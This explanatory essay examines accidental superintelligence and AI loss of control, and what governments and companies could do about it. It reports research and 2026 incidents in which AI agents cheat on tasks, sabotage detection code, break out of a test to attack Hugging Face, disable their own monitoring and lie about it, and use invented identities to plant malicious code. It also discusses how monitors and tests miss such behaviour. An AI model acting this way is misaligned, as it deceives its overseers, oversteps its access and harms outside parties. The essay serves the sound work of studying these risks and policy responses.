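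All these researchers used deliberately harmful examples, but MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, came closer to ordinary practice. They gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on some of the company's real tasks, where cheating worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it began to misbehave in other ways. Asked to work on a project to detect cheating, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated but misbehaved much less elsewhere.

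A company that trains a downloaded model on company records could cause such a change by accident. If the records show staff misleading customers, the model might learn to mislead the staff too. But answering one question in five with hostility is very different from pursuing a plan for months. These experiments show that bad traits can arise unplanned, and provide much less evidence that those traits would form a stable goal.

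### Was the Hugging Face attack part of the way to a takeover?

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing brought these concerns together. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, wrote in August that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was comparing it with publicly known cases from six months earlier, in which a single agent might edit a test to make it pass, or read an answer file. The attack involved far more agents, and they cooperated much better, pursued much more ambitious projects and tried much harder to deceive the grader.

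The 50% is Cotra's rough sense of how far behaviour had moved along a scale that nobody has measured, not a probability, and the rest could be much harder. She thought another jump of the same size could lead agents to keep hidden copies of themselves running inside an AI company, which she calls a rogue deployment. She expected the leading agents to be capable of this within about six months, but she did not predict a takeover by then.

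In her scenario, the hidden agents would weaken the company's security and monitoring and recruit newer, more capable models. Meanwhile, the company would hand more of its work to AI, until the agents effectively controlled the company and the development of its next models. If governments and armed forces also depended on those models by then, the agents could seize power over them too. A rogue deployment would also meet Boudry and Friederich's condition for AI systems to go feral, because the agents would control their own copying.

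Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) likewise calls the attack a warning shot and reports that researchers think better security alone won't prevent similar incidents.

Other writers object to describing the agents as rebels. In Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026), Glyn Moody calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes good headlines but hides many important issues. On this reading, OpenAI's agents tried far too hard to pass a test. In *Tracing the rogue ideology of the frontier labs to their product choices* (2026), the newsletter writer Sam says that people see such incidents either as signs of careless security and testing or as signs that models are about to escape their makers' control. Sam says the leading AI companies broadly take the second view, and notes that cynics suspect a publicity stunt.

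Moody's article also describes a case at Britain's AI Security Institute, where an agent in a security test tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the people who maintained the project, invented several identities and used them to persuade a real maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

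Excessive effort is probably an accurate description of this behavior, but not a very reassuring one. Instrumental convergence predicts that, even without hostility, a system trying hard enough to reach an ordinary goal will gain access it shouldn't have and interfere with the people checking its work. These agents did both. The description matters more for predicting what comes next, because an agent trying only to pass a test has no obvious reason to keep hidden copies running for months after the test is over.

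Some of the agents' behaviour doesn't fit that description well. Cotra reports that they often helped one another or the group when this did nothing for their own task, and that some risked failing so that others could learn. Those agents may have had little to lose, but their assigned test didn't include helping other agents.

*Anthropic isn't talking in that much detail in public* offers a more alarming explanation, which is that OpenAI was training several models while a message board was active, and this created a feedback loop of bad behaviour. Training may then have strengthened both cheating and communication, and the models could have carried these habits into later work. How much this contributed is uncertain, because much of what happened inside OpenAI before the attack is still unknown.

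### What could happen to people?

Extinction is the worst possible outcome. A superintelligence might kill people because they could interfere with it, or because it wanted the land, energy and materials they live on. It would need a way to do this, such as an engineered disease, and a way to survive afterwards. Computers need power stations, repairs and chip factories, all of which depend on people. A system that killed everyone too early would soon stop running, so it would have a reason to wait until robots could do this work.

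People could also survive but permanently lose control. Boudry and Friederich mention Russell's comparison with gorillas, whose future depends almost entirely on what humans decide. Most people who harm gorillas have nothing against them and want the forest for something else. Life under a superintelligence could be comfortable or miserable, but people could not change it.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe a slower way to reach a similar result in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. A government that needs citizens to pay taxes and soldiers to obey orders can't ignore them completely. If AI does the work, generates the tax revenue and fights the wars, the pressure to serve people weakens. Each decision to replace people with AI may be sensible by itself, since a company that refuses to use AI could lose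 to one that uses it. People could eventually have little influence without any AI system attacking anyone.

This fits a patchwork AGI especially well, since it would not arrive at a single moment and there would be no obvious attacker. But people would still own companies and vote, and they could use AI to protect their interests. The outcome depends on whether they act before their ownership and votes become mostly symbolic.

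An accidental system may be more likely to cause a limited disaster than extinction. It might become able to cause great harm before it could survive people's response. For example, it could shut down hospitals or banks across several countries while still running on computers that someone could disconnect. Thousands of people might die, but the survivors would learn from the disaster.

Finally, an unplanned superintelligence might coexist peacefully with people. Its goals might be bounded, or it might have learned a real concern for people from the text that trained it. Boudry and Friederich mention the possibility of AI systems that are neither fully obedient nor hostile, but live in a kind of symbiosis with humanity. No physical or logical law rules this out, but relying on it would be risky because nobody would have done anything to make it happen.

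### How likely do experts think a catastrophe is?

Survey answers depend a great deal on the question and on who is asked. In late 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asking different groups slightly different questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Question about extinction or disempowerment | Median | Mean |
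|---|---|---|
| Would future AI advances cause it? | 5% | 16.2% |
| Would human inability to control future advanced AI systems cause it? | 10% | 19.4% |
| Would future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years? | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high probabilities. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance.

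The second question covers only some of the ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe, so its answer should be no higher than the answer to the first. Its median was twice as high, perhaps because the words "inability to control" made respondents think of a particular danger. The figures are better evidence that many researchers take the risk seriously than of how large the risk is. They also combine extinction with a permanent loss of power, and many people would consider these very different outcomes.

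In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3% among experts on AI risk and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. After months of debate, the two groups still disagreed almost as much as they had at the start. Superforecasters' success at predicting elections or wars may not carry over to an event with no precedent, but people who choose to study AI risk may be more worried than others to begin with.

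Both studies predate the incidents of 2026, and neither asked about a superintelligence that emerged by accident. Many experts may also not have considered the main argument for danger, known as instrumental convergence. When Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for a 2025 study of why they disagree, only 21% had heard of it, and the least worried were the least familiar with such ideas. Learning about these ideas may have made some experts more worried, or worried experts may have been more likely to look for them.

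## Would anyone notice, and what could be done in the first days?

A company would notice that its mail software had become generally intelligent only if it had a test for that ability, a threshold for raising an alarm, and someone who watched the results and could act on them. Anthropic had all three in April 2026, so it learned how good Claude Mythos Preview was at hacking before it released the model widely. The company with the mail software probably has none of them, so its staff would see only that the mail was being handled properly.

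Choosing an alarm threshold is difficult because dangerous behaviour is rare. Suppose a company runs ten million agent tasks a day and ten of them are dangerous. A monitoring program that catches 90% of the dangerous tasks and wrongly flags one harmless task in a thousand will raise nine real alarms and about 10,000 false ones a day. If each alarm takes a person ten minutes to check, the company needs about 200 people working full time. It can raise the threshold to get fewer false alarms, but then it will miss more of the dangerous tasks.

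### No agreed alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that people would not agree that AGI was close, even if the evidence was good. He thought a fire alarm is useful mainly because it lets everyone leave the building at once without looking foolish. Smoke under a door is also evidence of fire, but people who see it tend to look at one another and stay put. In a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, smoke came into a room where people were filling in forms. Of those who were alone, 75% reported it, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it.

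Yudkowsky didn't expect any event before AGI to serve as an alarm, because experts could always explain why the latest result didn't count. Even people close to a breakthrough can misjudge how far off it is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later.

The reaction to the Hugging Face attack fits this argument fairly well. Cotra thought the attack was more than halfway to an AI takeover, while others saw careless testing by an AI company. Some developers now publish the level of dangerous ability at which they would add safeguards. This is a kind of alarm, but each developer sets its own. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, found no consensus on which abilities could lead to a loss of control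 or what the best warning signs are. It also found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes a scale from level 0, normal operation, to level 5, where people's means of control have failed and corrections no longer work. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in systems that people are using. The signs of level 4 include widespread incidents, deliberate concealment, measurable harm, and three or more kinds of warning behaviour in a single case. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to deceive a grader, gained access they shouldn't have had and harmed another company, which sounds like level 4. But they were taking part in a test, and the incident was not widespread, so officials could reasonably disagree about the level.

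### Signs of a patchwork AGI

A network of agents is harder to test than a single model because nobody can put the whole network through a test at once. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, across enough fields to count as general. They would also track the hardest tasks the best groups can do and how often new combinations of agents produce new abilities. They would map which agents communicate with each other and look for stable, busy clusters that could serve as "intelligence cores".

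Showing that no member of a group could solve a problem alone takes a lot of computation, since someone has to give each member the problem with the same resources as the whole group. The difficulty of the tasks the group solves is easier to track, but it also rises when individual agents improve. A better warning would be a growing gap between what the best group and the best single agent can do.

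The map of communications looks the most practical. At OpenAI, a single coordinator was sending hundreds of assignments within a day of the first message, and a map would probably have shown it clearly. But OpenAI owned all the computers involved. In an economy where agents belong to thousands of companies, each company sees only its own agents' messages. Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents trade in a controlled market that records every transaction and links each agent to a legal owner. That would make a map possible, but only for agents that join the market.

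### Why tests can miss an ability

Developers have sold models without knowing everything they could do. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Kojima, Gu and colleagues added the words "Let's think step by step" to a set of arithmetic problems. This raised the accuracy of an OpenAI model that customers were already using from 17.7% to 78.7%, with no change to its parameters. A test therefore shows the minimum a model can do, and someone may later find a prompt, a tool or a combination with other agents that gets much more out of it.

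Good test results are also harder to interpret when a model considers that it might be in a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This doesn't show that the model believed it was being tested or behaved differently as a result.

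Suppose a model behaves well in all of 1,000 tests. If every test is informative, its true rate of bad behaviour is probably below 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If only the 4% that it did not identify as possible tests are informative, that leaves 40 tests, and the true rate could be as high as 7%. The 7% figure is deliberately pessimistic, because a model may behave just as well when it does not identify a situation as a possible test. Running more tests that the model recognises cannot settle which figure is closer to the truth.

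Somani and colleagues say that most of this testing happens before release and that developers do it themselves, with few outside checks. They add that detection is especially difficult for models that anyone can download and modify. An ordinary company is likely to use such a model in its software, and no developer would be monitoring it afterwards.

### Computing power and records

A large AI system is hard to hide while someone is building it. With cooling, 100,000 modern AI chips draw more than 100 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes. The chip makers, the electricity company and the owner of the building would all know about it. Even a secret project with a thousand rented chips would cost someone millions of dollars a year.

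Running a finished model takes much less hardware and electricity than training one. One copy of a large model may need only a server or two, drawing perhaps 10 or 20 kilowatts, and would not stand out in a data centre. An unplanned intelligence that appeared in existing software would already have a computer and electricity, so it would become conspicuous only if it tried to grow.

Computers also keep records, which let investigators reconstruct the Hugging Face attack in detail. But records help only once someone reads and understands them. Information Age's *1,200 AI agents went rogue inside OpenAI* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that when its staff rebuilt the system that held the first message board, the wider implications of the board and the agents' internet access "were not yet understood". The staff noticed the traffic but treated it as an engineering fault.

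Agents can also interfere with the monitoring. In October 2026, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that agents in two recent cases had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and that one then falsely denied it. OpenAI said the cause might be harmless persistence, but it had no explanation it found satisfying. Both cases were discovered, so the monitoring did not fail completely. The counter-case therefore gives more reason to expect that people would discover an event eventually than that they would discover it in time.

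### How late were past discoveries?

OpenAI found evidence of its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack nine days after most of them had joined it. By 16 October 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, the company had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, so the public learned of many of them weeks or months after they happened.

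In June, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay includes the time OpenAI took to find the breach and the time it took to report it. A government can shorten only the reporting time by law.

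For comparison, the agents on OpenAI's message board grew from one to about 1,200 in five days, and three months is 18 times as long. The published cases probably understate the typical delay, because they include only incidents that somebody eventually noticed. But most of them did little harm, and an attack that shut down a bank would get attention within minutes. A system that gains access and does nothing obvious with it is likely to stay hidden longest.

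### Stopping the affected system

The company that runs a system can usually stop it within minutes and needs nobody's permission. Doing so also halts the system's ordinary work, such as sorting mail or serving customers. It may be hard to find everything that needs stopping, since an agent may have started other programs or passed work to agents elsewhere. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want any off switch to stop all the work an agent has delegated. They also want a safe way to restart in case of a false alarm.

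They suggest giving some automatic systems the power to act, because people may be too slow. Stock exchanges already do something similar. If American share prices fall by 7% in a day, trading normally stops for 15 minutes without anyone having to decide. A similar system for agents might first limit how often the busiest ones can communicate and, as a last step, pause all non-essential agents. The trigger could be a sudden rise in messages, or a group of agents taking an unusual share of the computing power. These steps would cause little enough disruption to use on weak evidence, which matters if most alarms are false.

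Governments can also act quickly. On the afternoon of 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order from the Trump administration to stop foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both were offline that night, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Anthropic complained that the order did not specify the security concern, and said the power to block unsafe models should come from a fair and transparent process set out in law. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, reported on 1 July that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls without explaining them.

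The order took effect within hours, and customers lost access to the models for almost three weeks. But this was a favourable case, because the government knew which company to call, the company obeyed, and both models ran on computers it controlled.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The government relied on an export law in June because it had no law meant for the purpose. According to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), nothing currently requires developers to keep a working way to shut their systems down. On 23 July, Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to require one.

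The U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to companies that offer an AI system to others, used more than $100 million worth of computing to develop it, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to cut off users, stop the model from running, and shut down the whole system. They would also have to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it.

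The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after deciding, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a qualifying incident had occurred. The incident could be interference with a shutdown, an attempt by the system to hide an ability from a monitor, unintended conduct that killed at least ten people or did $100 million of damage, or a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its makers did not intend. The company would have to save the model's parameters and records. It could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the request would not suspend the order. It could later go to court.

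Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. A company that earned $500 million a year from the system would take in about $1.4 million a day, so it would have to obey. A company that earned $50 billion a year would take in about $137 million a day and might find it cheaper to pay than to obey, at least for a while.

The bill would be poorly suited to an unplanned superintelligence. It excludes incidents that happen during structured testing, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face attack began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. A lawyer could argue that the testing ended once the agents broke into another company, and that some of them ran a publicly available model. The bill doesn't settle whether the exclusion would still apply. It would also not cover most small companies or anyone running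 a downloaded model for private use. A patchwork AGI might have no single operator to receive the order.

At the end of November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in January. If it passes, the department will have 90 days to write the detailed rules. In September, Senator John Kennedy also planned a kill-switch bill, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote.

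### Isolation, and whether it can hold

If a company can't find every copy of a system, it can disconnect the network the copies run on. The company's engineers can do this in minutes, and its internet provider can cut the connection almost as quickly. A law firm might manage without a connection for a week, but a hospital could lose access to test results and prescriptions. Somani and colleagues warn that ordinary security measures such as firewalls may not be enough, and that containment may fail if the system already controls many resources by the time anyone notices.

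People have argued about whether isolation could hold a superintelligence since at least 1993, when Vinge called such confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner could do ten years of planning in about five minutes of the masters' time, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually find a way out. He also doubted that anyone could build effective rules into the machine's mind, because strict rules would make it less capable than rivals without them, and competition would favour the rivals.

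According to Vinge, Drexler disagreed and thought people could confine superhuman machines, examine their results and use them safely. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* later gave reasons for this view. People could ask several AI systems with different training and information to check one another's answers. If the systems had no lasting memory of past exchanges, they would find it hard to cooperate against their users.

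Vinge's example works only if there is a way out. Thinking faster doesn't create one, and the prisoner still has to wait for information from outside. If the masters answer one question a day, the prisoner gets 21 answers in three weeks, even though it has had more than 50,000 years of thinking time. A machine with no outside contact would be easy to hold, but useless. The danger grows with the number of answers people want from it, and they will want many, because they keep it running to get answers.

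Vinge and Drexler also imagined different machines. Vinge's prisoner exists continuously and wants to escape, while Drexler's systems stop after answering a question and have no reason to escape. An unplanned superintelligence would probably be closer to Vinge's, because nobody would have built it to Drexler's design. It might not need to escape, since the mail software would already be connected to the internet.

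OpenAI's agents found a way to get internet access when they were supposed to have none, and they were nowhere near a million times faster than people. But OpenAI had weakened its safeguards for the test, so the case shows that current agents can get out of a badly sealed environment but is weaker evidence about a well-sealed one.

### Passwords and data centres

An AI system can do little on other people's computers without passwords, keys or accounts. Whoever issued them can cancel them, and cancelling a single account takes seconds. If a system has collected thousands of passwords from different companies, each company has to learn of the theft, work out which accounts are affected and replace their passwords, which could take days or weeks. Other software that uses a cancelled key will stop working until someone updates it. An agent registry like the one in the DeepMind proposal would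 be faster, because overseers could block an agent's identity everywhere at once.

Shutting down a data centre is a cruder step. The owner can switch it off, or an electricity company can cut its power, although backup generators may keep the computers running for a day or more. It is less clear when a government could order a shutdown. Section 706 of America's Communications Act gives the president wartime powers to close facilities for wire communication, but no president has used them to shut down part of the internet. The Center for a New American Security, or CNAS (2025), found that the US government's AI Action Plan left open questions about who has authority over what.

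A large data centre may serve thousands of customers who have nothing to do with the dangerous system, so the cost could be very high. On a simple calculation, a shutdown is worthwhile if

*p* > *C* / *L*,

where *p* is the probability of a disaster that the shutdown would prevent, *C* is the cost of the shutdown and *L* is the loss from the disaster. If a shutdown costs $100 million and the disaster would cost $100 billion, a probability above 0.1% is enough. But an official who followed this rule exactly at the threshold would be wrong 999 times out of 1,000. Few officials would keep their jobs long enough to be right.

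Practice might help people act sooner. The institute that proposed the warning scale ran exercises in April and June 2025 about a loss of control at a leading AI company. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that monitoring and response lagged well behind what models could do. Gruetzemacher (2026) notes that there is much research on preventing a loss of control but very little on what to do after one.

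### Coordination between states

If a system has copies in several countries, no single government can order all of them shut down. Officials can call one another within hours, but this helps only if they already know whom to call and trust the answer. They would also have to reveal what they know about the attack, including weaknesses in their own computers.

People would probably argue first about who was responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants advised an American president during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants favoured very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the AI itself. Retaliating against China for something a machine did would be another disaster. An agent inside a foreign health service's computers, as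 in the Medicare case, could easily look like espionage.

Many participants thought that existing capabilities would not be enough, and that an effective response might be almost impossible once the agents had spread so widely. They wanted faster analysis of attacks, sturdier infrastructure and a detailed plan prepared in advance. The exercise is evidence of what participants believed in an invented situation, but they could not test whether their plans would work.

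Countries can prepare without first agreeing on a treaty. Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, suggests extending international bodies' existing arrangements. The Financial Stability Board, for example, coordinates responses to financial crises and could do the same for a crisis caused by AI. Some governments have also begun planning at home. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* reports that a Chinese standards committee issued a guide to security emergencies in generative AI services in September 2025.

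### If the system has already spread

The worst case is a hostile superintelligence that has copies around the world and no longer needs people to maintain its machines. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three responses that the United States might be able to attempt alone and at short notice.

| Response | What it would take | Main problems |
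|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions at high altitude | About 150 explosions to cover a tenth of the world's land | Damage to power grids, a risk of nuclear war, and uncertain effects on computers inside buildings |
| A worldwide internet shutdown | Control of many organisations, or the disconnection of hundreds of sites and cables | Severe economic harm, and the system would survive on the computers it already had |
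| AI tools that compete with the system for computers or delete it | Software that nobody has built | The tools might fail or escape control themselves |

Electromagnetic pulses could do more harm to people than to the machine, which might have shielded equipment and backup copies. Other nuclear powers would also see what looked like a first strike and might retaliate before anyone could explain.

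Shutting down the internet seems milder but would be difficult, because its designers built it to survive the loss of its parts. The most practical target is the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its central servers, nine of them with headquarters in the United States. Most lookups would probably fail after a day without those servers. But a capable machine might manage without the names, which mainly help people. Cutting cables would be slower and would need agreement from many countries. Even if a shutdown worked, people would have to find and remove every copy of the machine mind without using the internet to coordinate.

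The AI tools resemble the self-copying programs in Tierra, but they would be released onto real computers to use up the resources that the hostile system needs. A version that found and deleted the system would do less collateral damage, but it would have to be capable enough to beat a superintelligence and still obey the people who released it.

Vermeer doesn't expect any of these to be a reliable solution, and concludes that prevention matters more because the remedies are so poor. He deliberately left out smaller measures, such as dividing up networks or cutting the power to particular data centres, and thinks these would probably be better when people can identify the target. They depend on finding the system while it is still in a few known places, so the months of delay in the recent cases are more worrying than the lack of a worldwide off switch.

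## Can it be prevented?

Because a law against deliberately building a superintelligence can't prevent an accidental one, people have to limit the conditions that produce it. Factories that handle enriched uranium do this. Enough uranium in one place will start a chain reaction whatever the workers intended, so safety rules limit how much each container may hold and how close together containers may stand.

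Engineers can calculate safe limits for uranium because physicists know how much of it will sustain a chain reaction. Nobody knows how much computing power, or how much communication between agents, would produce a general intelligence. Any limit on these would therefore be a guess, and setting it cautiously would prohibit many harmless systems.

Some existing proposals would cap the computing power used for training. Others would restrict AI that improves AI, ban systems with certain dangerous traits, require approval before a model's release, or control how agents connect to one another. A cap on training mostly addresses the risk that a single trained system gains unplanned abilities, while controls on connections mostly address the risk of a patchwork AGI. Hand-written programs need the least attention because almost no process selects for the more intelligent ones.

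### A treaty to limit computing power

The strictest detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The book's website carries *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) developed a closely related version in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The general idea dates back at least to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which also proposed a moratorium on AI systems above a set amount of computation.

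Both MIRI drafts divide training runs by size.

| Computation in one training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Less than 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |

The website's draft also bans using more than 10²³ FLOP to further train an existing model. GPT-6 Astra's training took about 940 times the ban's threshold, so the treaty would rule out new models anywhere near that scale.

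Under the draft treaty, developers who exceed the computation limits without permission are legally presumed to be trying to build a superintelligence. Inspectors therefore only have to measure the computation and don't have to prove intent.

To measure it, they would track the specialised chips that large training runs need. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. At full speed, 16 H100s would take two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. Countries would have 120 days to find and register their larger groups of chips. Inspectors could install cameras, measure electricity use and rerun some of the declared work to check that it matched. If they suspected a hidden site, its government would have to let them in within 24 hours.

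A cap on computation alone would not work for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run at the limit could match GPT-6 Astra in a little over six years. The treaty would therefore also ban research into better training methods, more efficient AI chips and kinds of AI beyond machine learning. Scher and colleagues say they aren't happy about restricting research, but they think it is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. However, in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), a talk on the same proposal, Scher acknowledged that it is hard to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work.

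#### Would the treaty stop an accident?

A company that trained its own mail software would go unnoticed under the treaty. Further training a downloaded model with 70 billion parameters on 100 million word fragments would take about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per fragment. That is less than a hundredth of the amount that requires approval.

The treaty would help less directly, by capping large training runs and so limiting how capable a model the mail company can download. But it is meant to preserve access to existing models, which have become much more capable since Scher and colleagues proposed it in November 2025. They warned that if developers had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would have to control the running of models as well as their training, which would be far more intrusive.

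The research ban also has a gap. The website's draft restricts only methods that change a model's parameters, which leaves out methods such as prompting. The most likely way for a patchwork AGI to appear suddenly is through a new program that coordinates thousands of existing agents, and such a program might not change any parameters. The treaty's agency could widen the definition, but only after someone had recognized the danger.

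A method that needed little computing power, like the one Steven Byrnes expects, would also escape the cap. Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement could not withstand such a method, and rely on the research ban to prevent it. Under the website's draft, each country would set up a secure way to report and contain discoveries that researchers make by accident.

### Bills, laws and declarations

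No American law yet limits the development of superintelligence. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 bills had reached the floor of the House of Representatives. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the broadest ban, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced development. Casar has since called a narrower ban on self-improving AI a priority for the next Congress. A ban based on listed traits can cover a system that becomes superintelligent by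 accident, because it can apply whatever the makers intended. But someone has to test for the traits, and can find them only after they have emerged.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three other proposals, which would regulate the leading developers without banning their work. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

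Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest proposal. Two Democrats and a Republican released an outline on 19 November and a draft text on 2 December. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Testing before internal use matters because most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran an unreleased model. The regulator could also limit how quickly a company's models gain abilities and require human oversight of AI research, in effect banning research that AI carries out entirely by itself. Developers would be liable for harm to outsiders even when they had not intended what their models did.

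*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) adds that violations would carry civil penalties. The government would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the act would take effect after 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those provisions would take effect in July 2028, well after the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher.

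Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model. This might catch an unplanned ability that testers thought to look for, but it would come too late for a model that was already dangerous inside the company before its release.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that this was seven weeks after they published the much longer draft it came from. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, the original would have required large developers to publish reports and undergo independent audits. Trahan's revised version sets no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the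 earlier draft covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue. Its definition of a serious incident also left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control. A small company could therefore have an accident without breaking that draft's rules or having to report it.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. These powers don't depend on what a developer intended. But some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers tests like the one behind the Hugging Face attack, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026). Reuters,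 citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December.

International commitments are much weaker. On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. Two weeks earlier, six countries and ten companies had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

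| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Could it reach an unplanned system? |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's treaty | Draft | Mostly by limiting the models that ordinary software can use |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced, not law | Yes, if someone tests for the listed traits |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Yes, inside a leading AI company |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced, not law | Only if tests before release reveal the danger |
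| FRONTIER Act | Revised, not law | Mainly through audits of large developers |
| EU AI Act | In force | Yes, for general-purpose models, but perhaps not during research |
| UN framework | Proposed | Too early to tell |
| Paris Call | Signed, voluntary | Only through shared alerts |

Apart from the treaty's chip controls, these measures mostly apply to companies that know they are building advanced AI, so they would cover an unexpected jump at OpenAI or Anthropic much better than one in a mail program or a network of agents with many owners.

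### Safeguards for networks of agents

Tomašev and colleagues designed their safeguards for such a network. They propose four layers, because they don't expect any one safeguard to be enough.

The first layer is the design of the market in which agents trade services. Each agent would have a registered role that limited the tools and data it could use. An agent might have to leave a deposit before taking a risky job, and would lose it if it behaved maliciously. Small taxes on transactions would discourage agents from flooding one another with requests. Barriers would prevent an agent that runs code from directly contacting one that holds sensitive data. If the network suddenly improved at many tasks, automatic controls could limit its computing power or switch off tools that let agents modify themselves.

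The second layer is a set of standards for each agent. Before entering the market, an agent would have to resist malicious instructions, stop when an authorised person told it to, and keep a record that people could check. These standards aren't sufficient, because in Sumer Vaid's experiments on cheating, agents that behaved well alone often cheated after seeing a teammate do it.

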